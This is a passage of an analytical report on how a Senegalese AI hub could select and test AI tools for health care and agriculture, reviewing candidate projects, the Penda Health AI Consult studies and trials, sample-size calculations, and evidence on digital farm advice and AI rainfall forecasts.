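Error counts don't measure how serious the errors are. Missing 6,000 cases of severe malaria does far more harm than writing 7,200 unnecessary prescriptions for vitamins, so the health ministry has to consider how serious each kind of error is as well as how often it happens.

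### Rwanda's first five projects

The New Times described the Rwandan projects in some detail, which makes it possible to hold them up against these criteria.

| Project | What it would do | Organisation named |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine | Assess symptoms, give advice in Kinyarwanda and arrange remote consultations, including on basic phones | Irembo, the developer |
| Medicine supply | Forecast demand, compare prices and evaluate suppliers | Rwanda Medical Supply, the user |
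| Ultrasound | Let nurses and midwives estimate the stage of a pregnancy and spot high-risk cases in under ten minutes | None |
| Farm advice | Advise smallholders on crops, pests, soil and markets by WhatsApp, text message, voice or a local agent | None |
| School marking | Mark photographed answer sheets in English and mathematics for grades 1 to 5 | None |

Medicine forecasting looks like the strongest choice. Its obvious owner is the organisation that already buys and distributes medicines. A small team in one place can use it, so the benefit doesn't depend on thousands of nurses changing their habits. Success is easy to measure by checking whether clinics have the medicines in stock. The main risk is poor data on how much medicine clinics use.

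Ultrasound addresses a specific need, but every clinic needs a device and someone to repair it. Telemedicine could reach the most people but also do the most harm, since a wrong answer about symptoms may keep a sick person at home. The farm service covers so many subjects that success would be hard to define, so it would help to begin with one crop and one decision.

The case for using AI to mark schoolwork draws on similar systems in India, which completed 6.23 million assessments in a year. That is good evidence that teachers can use such a system on a very large scale, but it doesn't show whether children learned more. A hub would want to know what the Indian teachers did with the marks and whether they spent the time they saved on teaching.

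All five projects on the list address problems a minister would recognise, which is a clear strength. But only the medicine project has a named public body that would still be responsible for the tool in 2030.

### Candidates in Senegal

Senegal already has AI tools that the hub could consider, though most of those on record began as research-grant projects rather than mature products. The largest group comes from Grand Challenges Senegal, an innovation fund hosted by the Institut Pasteur de Dakar's foundation. In December 2024 the Institut Pasteur de Dakar (2024) announced the winners of the fund's first two calls. The AI round went to ten teams from outside the institute, eight of them in Senegal. The institute's own three projects were two rapid diagnostic tests and a virus surveillance study, none of them described as AI.

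This round was part of a joint call by several national funds, worth up to $5.5 million according to the Institut Pasteur de Dakar. The call was for AI tools from the outset, so the teams looked for things a language model could do. That is a reasonable approach for a research fund, but the hub would then have to establish that the tools were needed.

Kajou Senegal planned a chatbot with a database of health information that people could question by speech or text, in French or Wolof. It would work over slow connections, and offline from a memory card in the phone. Under the testing plan in the Gates Foundation's *My Daily Health*, experts would judge the answers, and Kajou would hand out 1,000 cards and survey the users. These tests would show whether the answers were correct and whether people liked the service, but not whether anyone's health improved.

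The two accounts of the project differ on who the users are. The foundation's grant page refers to rural populations in general, while the Institut Pasteur de Dakar presents the chatbot as a source of advice for community health workers. This matters for selection because a trained health worker may notice a bad answer, while a villager using the chatbot alone has no trained person to catch it. The health ministry could also plausibly own a tool for its own network, but it is less obvious which public body would be responsible for one that villagers use directly.

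**Tech Care For All's guideline tool** is meant for training health workers, not for advising doctors during consultations. The company runs the Medical Learning Hub, a training platform that hospitals already use to host courses, test staff and issue certificates. Gates Foundation's *Transforming Healthcare Education* describes a plan to add ChatGPT to the platform to turn static guidelines into interactive lessons, and to try it out in continuing education at four large hospitals in Senegal. Using the existing platform is an advantage because staff already know it. The benefit is harder to estimate, because staff have to take the lessons, remember them and then treat patients differently, and some of the effect will be lost at each stage.

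Mamadou Alpha Diallo's team at Cheikh Anta Diop University proposed to use ChatGPT-4 to predict infectious-disease outbreaks, identify priority areas, evaluate policies and write messages for health workers, policymakers and the public, according to the Gates Foundation's *AI Applications in Infectious Diseases in Africa*. These uses amount to at least four products. As described, the project would fail the first step because it doesn't identify a specific decision that a specific official would make differently. The team could fix this by choosing one, such as which districts should get mosquito nets before the rains. It would also have to repeat any tests it ran on ChatGPT-4, because OpenAI has since replaced that model.

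Université Gaston Berger in Saint-Louis, which won a grant in the fund's first call, proposed a much narrower project, an early warning system for Rift Valley fever, a disease that spreads from livestock to people. The system would combine weather, environmental and animal health data and send alerts to farmers and health workers. A hub could test such a system against past outbreaks before spending anything on deployment.

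Among the other winners, the Dakar Institute of Technology had the clearest sign of existing demand. Its Weerwi app, which gives girls information on reproductive health, was handling around 10,000 interactions a month in late 2024. But those were with the old chatbot, and the grant was for a new one that runs on a large language model, so the figure is better evidence of need than of how well the new tool works. Haskè Ventures proposed an AI system to sort patients by urgency when they arrive at primary care facilities. Other teams were mapping bilharzia risk and working on the early detection of liver scarring and of squints in children.

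All of these describe what the teams intended to do, and none includes results. Two years after the announcement, the teams should have something to show, even if it is only an account of why a pilot never started. An inexpensive first step for the hub would be to write to every team, ask what happened and publish the replies. Accounts of failures would be especially useful because the next team is likely to have the same problems.

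### Tools designed in Senegal or proven tools from abroad

The preference for tools that Senegalese people design comes from Ba's account of the launch, not from a quoted official, so it may be less strict than it sounds. It does fit a strategy whose first pillar is digital sovereignty.

There are good reasons to favor tools built by local teams. A team in Dakar knows which medicines health posts stock and how people in Kaolack describe a fever, and it can drive to a clinic when something breaks. If a foreign company raises its prices or loses interest in a small market, the health ministry can do little about it. Even when a local team fails, the country still has engineers who can work on the next tool.

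The case for foreign tools rests mostly on time and evidence. A tool that has done well in a serious trial abroad has already passed a stage at which many tools fail. If a foreign tool could reach the 6,000-error level immediately and an equally good Senegalese one needed two more years, then on the illustration's figures, waiting would lead to 12,000 errors that clinics could have avoided. Independence may justify the delay, but the government should take those errors into account when it decides.

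However, foreign evidence is less useful than vendors suggest. A tool that worked in Indian clinics was used with Indian patients, drug lists and nurses, so it needs a new test in Senegal. It is more likely to pass that test than an unproven tool.

The two options also overlap in practice. Tech Care For All and the university team both planned to build on ChatGPT, an American product. In *Senegal, Meta Launch AI Accelerator for Local Startups*, Njoya describes a 2025 programme that encouraged Senegalese start-ups to use open-source AI, which they can adapt and run themselves, to reduce reliance on foreign technology. The partner in that programme, Meta, was also an American company.

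It makes more sense for the hub to decide which parts of a tool should be Senegalese than to require that every tool be Senegalese. Such a rule would mostly protect local start-ups from comparison with foreign tools, even though the start-ups may well win. Local provision matters most for the medical content, the Wolof language features, the patient data and the support staff, because these depend most on local knowledge and would suffer most if a foreign supplier left. It matters least for the underlying model, as long as the hub can replace it. If a well-tested foreign tool exists for an urgent problem, the hub should probably adopt it and pay a Senegalese team to adapt and maintain it. If no good tool exists, or if a local and a foreign candidate have similar evidence, the hub should back the local one.

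### How selection goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to choose the tool with the best demonstration. The founder plays the patient, speaks clear French into a new phone and gets an impressive answer. A clear sign of this mistake is that the judges have seen pitches, but nobody has seen records from an ordinary week in an ordinary clinic. Design contests encourage the habit. The event where Basinga spoke also honoured the winners of a challenge that had showcased more than 60 AI agents. Dira, a Kenyan start-up that helps teachers identify pupils who need attention, won $10,000. Dira may be excellent, but a design prize doesn't show that it helps pupils.

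A hub can also come to favour tools that suit its funder's interests. Some funders state those interests openly. GSMA, which represents mobile operators, only supports projects that use mobile technology. In Senegal the funder's influence would be harder to see. One sign would be a shortlist that fits the foundation's budget headings better than the health ministry's own list of problems. Another would be a first selection made up entirely of the foundation's past grantees. These include Kajou, Tech Care For All and the university team, which are among the better-known candidates and could win on merit. An open call with published reasons for each refusal would help outsiders judge whether they had.

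A hub can also be tempted to give every university a project and every ministry an app. If it does, the money will run out before any of them reaches a second region. A hub that has fifteen tools after its first year and has refused none is almost certainly not choosing between them.

Even a careful choice can be wrong, so the hub should decide before expanding a tool what results would lead it to stop. For example, it might agree with the health ministry to withdraw the fever app if, after six months, nurses use it in fewer than a quarter of visits. The two sides need to put this in writing early, because officials may be reluctant to propose withdrawing the app once a minister has publicly promoted it.

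## Testing whether a health tool helps patients

Once a hub has picked a health tool, it has to find out whether patients do better because of it. Researchers can check this in five steps:

1. whether the tool answers test questions correctly;
2. whether it gives sound advice on cases from local clinics;
3. whether health workers make better decisions with it;
4. whether their patients are healthier as a result;
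5. how much each improvement costs.

A tool that passes one step can still fail the next. Endless Health and The Agency Fund, which work on evaluating AI for development, also treat model performance as only the first level of their framework, separate from whether people adopt a product.

AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, probably has the fullest record of any AI tool in African primary care. Clinicians who had it made fewer errors, but a randomised trial did not show that their patients recovered better.

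### Test questions and local cases

*Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on 200 questions about maternal health and vaccination in Nigeria. The researchers had given one model extra training on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. It scored 4.9 percent higher overall and 5 percent higher on medical accuracy than the same model without that training. The researchers warn that extra training on poor data can make a model worse.

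Tests like this are quick and cheap, so a hub can use them to reject a weak model or check a new version before anyone installs it. They don't show what happens in a clinic, where a tired nurse might type only half a sentence about a child with a fever.

Cases from local clinics are a harder test. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses in three Kenyan counties. Most of the doctors had less than a year's experience. Six family physicians scored the answers without knowing which came from doctors and which from models. On a five-point scale for following medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. A model's answer cost less than two cents in fees, compared with $3.35 for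 a doctor's time.

The gap is large, but the test conditions favored the models. The doctors wrote by hand in a workshop and hadn't seen the scoring criteria, which rewarded complete answers. More importantly, a nurse had already examined each patient and written down what mattered. In a clinic, the model has only the information that the health worker notices and types in.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for a study in Rwanda, so it contains no results. To get closer to real practice, the researchers planned to record community health workers talking to patients in two districts, transcribe the conversations and use them to study whether language models could help with decisions.

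### Reading X-rays and scans

Tools that read medical images usually have to pass accuracy tests first. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Clinical Practice*, a review, cites a pooled analysis of 23 studies in which computers looked for tuberculosis in chest images from 124,959 patients. Sensitivity was 91 percent, meaning the computers flagged 91 of every 100 people who had the disease. Specificity was 65 percent, so they also flagged 35 of every 100 who did not.

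Suppose a mobile clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. At those rates, the software would find 18 of them and also flag 343 healthy people. Only 5 percent of the people it flags would be ill. That can still be a good result if the clinic has a laboratory test to show which of the 361 flagged people are ill, because the clinic can skip that test for the other 639. Without the laboratory test, the clinic would either treat hundreds of healthy people or ignore the software.

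The evidence for breast screening is similar. *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnosis and Treatment in Africa* describes a South African study in which Malherbe screened 1,617 women at a clinic in Gauteng with a physical examination and an AI tool. The review calls the tool a useful addition that may reduce unnecessary referrals to surgeons. But finding more tumours saves lives only if the women then get treatment. Similarly, the ultrasound project on Rwanda's list may spot high-risk pregnancies, but this helps only if the women can reach a hospital.

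### Fewer errors at Penda Health

AI Consult works inside the electronic record that Penda's clinicians fill in during a visit. When a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up warning but doesn't have to change anything.

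*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. These are relative reductions. The researchers' other figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it, which is one fewer error for every 14 visits.

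This result depended on coaching as well as software. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been due to chance, and clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. A hub that buys the software without paying for the coaching can expect results closer to those of the first month.

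The study has three weaknesses:

- The doctors rated notes and never saw patients. Some clinicians may have given the same care and described it better. The largest improvement, 32 percent, was in taking the patient's history, where a rating depends heavily on what the clinician writes down.
- Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. This makes individual ratings unreliable, but random disagreement usually hides a difference between groups and seldom creates one.
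- OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than 40 percent of them. Among those treated with the tool, 3.8 percent said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Harmful advice

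In 2024, clinicians at Penda used an earlier version of AI Consult, pressing a button to ask for advice. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice.

A larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion. A panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 percent. Most of the concerns were minor, but 37 were major. The most common problem was an unsuitable medicine.

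If the true rate was 7.8 percent, finding no harmful advice in a sample of 100 would be extremely unlikely. The two teams probably applied different standards, although the tool's instructions may also have changed between reviews. Either way, a hub shouldn't rely only on the organisation that runs a tool to judge its safety.

The clinicians' reactions were also worrying, because they seemed no better at spotting the tool's bad advice than at using its good advice. They included harmful advice, fully or partly, in their final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58 percent). Their first notes had raised safety concerns in 547 records, and the tool's advice helped to reduce the risk in only 118 of those (22 percent). The tool still removed more risks than it added, and follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm.

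Penda later built a safer way to look for such problems, a "shadow mode" in which AI Consult analyses visits and stores its advice without showing it to staff. Where clinics keep electronic records, the Senegalese hub could run a tool this way for a month and have local doctors review the advice before any nurse sees it.

### The trial that followed patients

The next study began four days after the 2025 error study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Because chance decided who used the tool, a difference in results is more likely to come from the tool. The results came out on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI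 clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

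Treatment failed slightly more often in the group with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than in the group without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent). But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

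The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the group with the tool but only 9 percent of those in the other group. If patients at that clinic do worse for unrelated reasons, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure is fairer, but an advantage that appears only after adjustment is weak support for a national programme. The adjusted advantage is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

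Other results were mixed:

- Physicians who reviewed 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool.
- The trial showed no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients.
- Experts judged 92 percent of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in fewer than one case in five.
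- None of the 33 serious events, which included six deaths, appeared to result from the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial but, according to Agweyu and colleagues, had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The disappointing main result is easier to trust because all of them had reason to want a success.

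The researchers also cite two other randomised trials of language-model chatbots from 2026. Tao and colleagues studied referrals to specialists, and Li and colleagues studied a primary care chatbot designed with a community.

As of early December 2026, there was no known published trial of a clinical AI tool in Senegal, though smaller studies may exist. The Nairobi results are only a rough guide to Senegal, because Penda's clinics are urban and private, with electronic records and regular audits. A rural health post in Senegal may have more errors to prevent, but a nurse there may lack the test or medicine that the tool recommends.

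### Why fewer errors did not bring measurably better health

One reason is that bad outcomes were rare. About 98 percent of patients in each group got through the 14 days without a treatment failure, so even a useful tool had few failures to prevent.

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. The failure rate in the group without the tool was 2.0 percent, exactly what their calculation assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated. Their assumption that software would halve the failure rate was weaker. By the same method, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would take about 32,000 patients. A separate analysis put the number needed for hospital admissions and deaths at more than 100,000.

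The follow-up was also short. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home", she said. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. The child could benefit enormously, but the benefit might not be visible two weeks after the visit. One case also can't show how often the tool helps in this way, or how often a warning sends a healthy child to a specialist.

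The two groups may also have differed less than intended. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could talk to each other. In the earlier study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some errors before any warning appeared. If the trial reassigned clinicians, some of those working without the tool had just spent eleven weeks using it.

Many errors also make little difference to health. If a clinician forgets to tell a patient with a cold when to come back, the cold still goes away.

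The tool may have no effect on patients' health. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but I think the better notes and the adjusted estimate make a small benefit more likely than none.

### The cost of each improvement

Agweyu and colleagues put the model fee at $0.04 per patient. If the tool prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits, as in the 2025 study, the fee comes to about $0.56 per error prevented.

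That low cost leaves out the computers, the electronic record, the support staff and the coaching. If including them raised the cost to a hypothetical $1 per visit, each avoided error would cost $14.

The cost of better health is far less certain, and nobody can estimate it reliably until a trial has shown that the tool helps patients. If the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, the $40 in fees would come to $8 per failure avoided. If it prevented 13, the figure would be about $3. If it led to one more failure per 1,000, the ministry would be paying for a tool that harmed patients.

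One result does favour the tool. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 lower per patient in the group with AI Consult, a saving that more than covers the model fee. The researchers decided to look at this only after the trial, so another study should check it.

### How many visits a trial needs

Suppose the Senegalese hub wants to know whether a tool cuts errors from 20 percent of visits to 17 percent, as in the earlier illustration. It has to settle two things before it starts the test.

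The **significance level** is the chance that a useless tool will appear to make a difference, usually set at 5 percent, or one trial in 20. **Power** is the chance of detecting a real effect. With 80 percent power, the trial would miss a true fall from 20 to 17 percent one time in five.

In the standard formula, these choices become the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.83) ÷ (0.20 − 0.17)² ≈ 2,620 visits per group

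The middle part measures how much results vary from visit to visit. The last part is the square of the difference the hub hopes to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of visits needed.

This calculation assumes that chance assigns each visit separately. In practice a nurse can't easily use a tool for one patient and forget its advice for the next, so researchers often assign whole clinics. Visits to the same clinic resemble each other because they share staff, equipment and local diseases. The **intra-clinic correlation** measures this resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (every visit to a clinic turns out the same way). Even a low value of 0.02 matters. With 100 visits from each clinic, the hub has to multiply the sample by:

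1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98

That raises the requirement to about 7,800 visits, or 79 clinics, in each group. Collecting more visits from each clinic helps less than one might expect:

| Visits per clinic | Clinics per group | Visits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 104 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 79 | 7,900 |
| 200 | 66 | 13,200 |
| 500 | 58 | 29,000 |

The hub would need at least 53 clinics in each group, no matter how many visits it collects data on. A pilot in eight health posts can't show whether the tool helps patients, even if it runs for years.

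The figures also depend on the 3-point fall applying to all visits. If staff use the tool in only half of them and it does nothing for the rest, the average fall is 1.5 points, and the trial needs more than 320 clinics per group at 100 visits each. Incomplete use of an installed tool, which reduced the benefit in the reach calculation, therefore also makes the trial harder.

A hub with a three-year grant could run one large trial at most. Approvals and contracts might take six months, installation and training three, the visits six, and the analysis six, so a trial that starts on the first day of the grant would report late in the second year. Doctors would also have to rate about 15,800 sets of notes, which would take more than 2,600 hours at ten minutes each. The trial would measure only errors, and measuring health outcomes would require an even larger one.

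Money is an even tighter constraint. EVAH's upper limit for a study of this kind is $3 million, which is close to the hub's entire share if the partnership money is split equally. The hub will need outside money for the trial, or a partner, such as a university, that can raise it.

### What EVAH asked for

EVAH is the most obvious source of that money. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a three-year programme whose findings will all be free to read online. Even if all $60 million went to studies, it would pay for only 20 of the largest ones, across three large regions.

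J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of social programmes, runs EVAH with the African Population and Health Research Center. J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026), open from 20 February to 1 April, covered clinical decision support tools that were ready for use and had already been shown to be accurate. Studies of tools early in deployment could last up to a year, and impact studies one to two years.

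Applicants could use randomised trials or other methods. EVAH wanted them to look at results including safety, workload, cost, patients' health and differences between groups such as women and men. The lead applicant had to be based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and at least 80 percent of the money had to go to organisations in these regions.

The exclusions would have ruled out several of the Senegalese candidates. EVAH does not fund tools that patients use directly, which excludes the version of Kajou's chatbot meant for villagers. A version for community health workers would have to connect to their supervision or digital systems, because EVAH also rejects stand-alone chatbots. It excludes dashboards for planners too, which rules out much of the outbreak project at Cheikh Anta Diop University. Haskè Ventures' system for sorting patients by urgency fits the subject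 best, if it has moved beyond a prototype.

J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* lists the call as closed. Applicants were to start hearing in June 2026 whether one of the funders would examine their proposal further, but no list of funded studies had appeared by early December. An impact study that began around then would report in late 2027 at the earliest, so the Senegalese hub will probably have to choose its first tools without EVAH's results.

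### Speed against proof

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Bill Gates thinks poorer countries may move faster than rich ones because "the need is so great" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). The announcement came five months before publication of the Nairobi trial, which the foundation had funded.

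One argument for introducing health tools quickly is that ordinary care can be bad. In the 2024 safety review, physicians saw a severe or life-threatening risk in 9 percent of the clinicians' own notes, before the tool had given any advice. Patients keep getting this care while a tool is being tested. Trial results also go out of date quickly. The Nairobi trial tested GPT-4o, and far stronger models were available by the time the results came out.

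The trial's estimate gives this argument some support. At five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 visits, a country with 1 million visits a year would have 5,000 fewer failures for each year that the ministry didn't wait. But the plausible range runs from 13,000 fewer to 1,000 more, and most failures are much less serious than a death. The trial recorded 196 treatment failures, while only 31 patients died or went to hospital.

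A useless tool also does damage by taking money and nurses' time that other care needs. Harm from a bad tool is hard to see because some patients do badly anyway and, once every clinic has the tool, there are no patients without it to compare them with. Regulators may not catch the harm either. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit.

The amount of evidence a health tool needs should depend on what care patients would get without it. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told the World Economic Forum that his organisation had put $170 million over four years into AI-based tuberculosis screening. Some of it served Sudanese refugees in Chad, in camps with no radiologists to read the X-rays. Good accuracy and a follow-up test are probably enough there. Stronger evidence is needed for a tool that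 might lead a trained nurse to change a correct decision, and stronger still for one that advises patients at home.

For most tools the hub can avoid much of the conflict, because it can't equip every health post at once. If a lottery decides which districts get the tool first, the districts still waiting provide the comparison, and the trial makes hardly anyone wait longer. Ministers would have to accept the lottery's order, even if their own region comes last. Horizon 1000 could do the same on a larger scale, since its 1,000 clinics are more than six times the 158 in the example.

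## Testing whether farm advice raises yields or income

Agriculture is the other sector Senegal has named for its hub, and most AI tools for small farmers give advice. In Clarke's interview, Mark Suzman lists local weather predictions, soil maps, fertiliser and seed recommendations, market prices and information on government support, increasingly available in Swahili and on basic phones. Some services also recognise pests and diseases. FarmerChat, an app from the non-profit Digital Green, takes spoken or typed questions and photographs of crops in more than 15 languages, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*.

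A trial has to measure use of the service, farming practice, yield and income separately, because a change in one may not lead to a change in the next. For example, if a groundnut farmer with a crop worth $500 follows advice to buy $25 of fertiliser and harvests 6 percent more, the extra groundnuts are worth $30. The farmer gains $5, not counting the extra work. If the neighbours do the same and the price falls by about 1 percent, the gain disappears.

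### One question from the phone to the answer

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI advisers that teams built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar with Gates Foundation money. In its example, the rains are late in Embu County, Kenya, and a bean farmer phones an AI adviser to ask in Swahili when to plant.

1. Speech recognition turns her recording into written Swahili.
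2. A translation model puts the question into English, the language of most of the farming manuals.
3. The software recognises a question about beans that depends on the weather, and requests a forecast from an outside provider.
4. A language model looks up planting advice for beans in a library of manuals and writes an answer that fits the forecast.
5. A translation model puts the answer into Swahili, and a synthetic voice reads it to her five to eight seconds after her question.

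Errors can enter at every step. One system transcribed a farmer's Hindi word for mushrooms as the word for mosquitoes and searched for the wrong thing. Translation models have translated one spelling of the word for rice as "money". The forecast may be wrong, the library may hold outdated advice or nothing on a local crop, and the language model may add something the manuals don't contain.

Small error rates add up across steps. If transcription, translation, forecast, retrieval, writing and translation back each worked 95 percent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, only about 74 percent of questions would pass through all six steps without a mistake.

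The farmer's question is often incomplete too. The right answer may depend on what grew in the field last year, how much fertiliser the farmer has already used and what she can afford. The farmer in Embu mentioned none of this. Agronomists who rated several models on a set of test questions gave every model high marks and found no clear difference between them. A hub would probably learn more from checking real calls from start to finish than from comparing models.

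One safeguard is to have a person check the AI's advice. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) tested a service in which government agricultural extension officers verify the AI's draft. The 36 farmers surveyed trusted the advice more because of this check, and most estimated that the service had saved most of their crop. These estimates are weak evidence because farmers can't know what they would have harvested without the advice.

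*Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) used a crop simulator to compare language-model advice on maize with standard regional recommendations over 11 seasons in two parts of South Asia. Simulation is a cheap way to screen out bad advice, but it can't show whether real farmers would follow good advice or could pay for it.

### Phone advice before language models

Researchers have tested simpler phone services for about two decades. Beach, Milliken and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the impacts of digital information interventions on agricultural development*, pooled 20 studies of services from 2005 to 2019, most of them in Africa. On average, fertiliser use rose by 23 percent, while yield and income each rose by 6 percent (margin of error 2 to 9 percent). The researchers found no clear effect on the use of improved seeds, and results varied widely between studies.

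Text messages have a small effect on what farmers do. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) combined six randomised trials with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages recommended farm lime, which reduces soil acidity, and in some trials particular fertilisers. They raised the share of farmers who followed the advice by 2 percentage points, measured by purchases in sales records and discount coupon use. The effect on lime looked larger when farmers were surveyed instead, which is a reason to distrust surveys that rely on memory. The study had no data on yields.

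Messages with more local detail, such as advice based on soil tests in the area, did no better than simple ones, and adding a phone call from a field officer didn't improve results either. This weakens the case for AI advisers, whose main selling point is advice tailored to each farmer. A conversation may still help in ways that a more detailed text message doesn't, but that would need to be tested in a trial.

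*The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial of a large service, in Odisha, eastern India. The researchers recruited 13,675 rice farmers and offered a randomly chosen half of them weekly voice messages and a hotline for questions. They surveyed the first 5,204 farmers over two main seasons.

- **Use:** 94 percent of the farmers who got the offer used the service in the first year and 84 percent in the second. In the first season they answered just over half of the calls.
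- **Practice:** knowledge and recommended practices improved slightly.
- **Yield:** the harvest per unit of land rose by 1.74 percent and the total harvest by 4.12 percent.
- **Income:** the estimate for profit was positive but very uncertain. A precise one would have needed about ten times as many farmers.

Satellite estimates of yield for all 13,675 farmers showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. The researchers think outdated field boundaries were part of the problem, since farmers don't plant the same area every year.

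Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit that built the Odisha service, employed two of the four researchers, and a third sat on its board. The modest results make it less likely that these ties influenced the findings. PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report* (2026) is more positive, reporting clear benefits in 13 of 15 trials that had a comparison group without digital advice. But that count includes trials that found improvements only in knowledge or practice, not in harvests.

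### AI forecasts of the rains

Farmers without irrigation depend heavily on the timing of the rains, because seed sown before steady rain may die and seed sown late has less time to grow.

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the start of the monsoon, up to four weeks ahead. The system combined Google's NeuralGCM and a European AI model with 125 years of Indian rainfall records, according to Agri Times (2026). *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) points out that general AI weather models are not trained specifically to predict when a rainy season starts. Researchers therefore first checked which models did this well in India. Senegal would have to repeat that check with data from its own rain gauges.

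The forecasts correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance that year, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). That result is encouraging, but it covers only one season and doesn't show whether the forecasts improved harvests.

A randomised comparison in Odisha might have filled part of that gap, but its registry entry lists it as completed and has no results. According to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, farmers in 57 areas got the forecast by voice call and text message, while those in 61 others got only the text. Because both groups received the forecast, the results would show the effect of adding calls to texts, not the effect of the forecast itself.

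The better evidence comes from trials of weather forecasts in general. The Innovation Commission counts six randomised trials of whether farmers respond to forecasts, and farmers responded in five. In the sixth, in Maharashtra, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month about prices, crops and weather, and may have overlooked the forecasts. Four trials that estimated profits or savings found gains of between $5 and $141 per farmer.

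A trial in the Indian state of Telangana shows why averages can mislead. Farmers received a forecast about 40 days before the monsoon that, according to J-PAL, would have been right in roughly 73 percent of the past fifty years. Those who had expected a shorter season than the forecast predicted spent 34 percent more on their crops before harvest, while those who had expected a longer one cut back. Both responses can be sensible, but they partly cancel out in an average, so researchers have to ask farmers what weather they expect before sending the forecast.

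### What is known about chat-based advisers

Results so far for advisers built on language models cover use and farming practices, and come mostly from users' own reports. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the five services in Kenya and Bihar, respondents were more satisfied than users of other digital farm services. But they were far from typical, since 30 percent had a university degree or similar qualification. A third did not find the information easy to understand.

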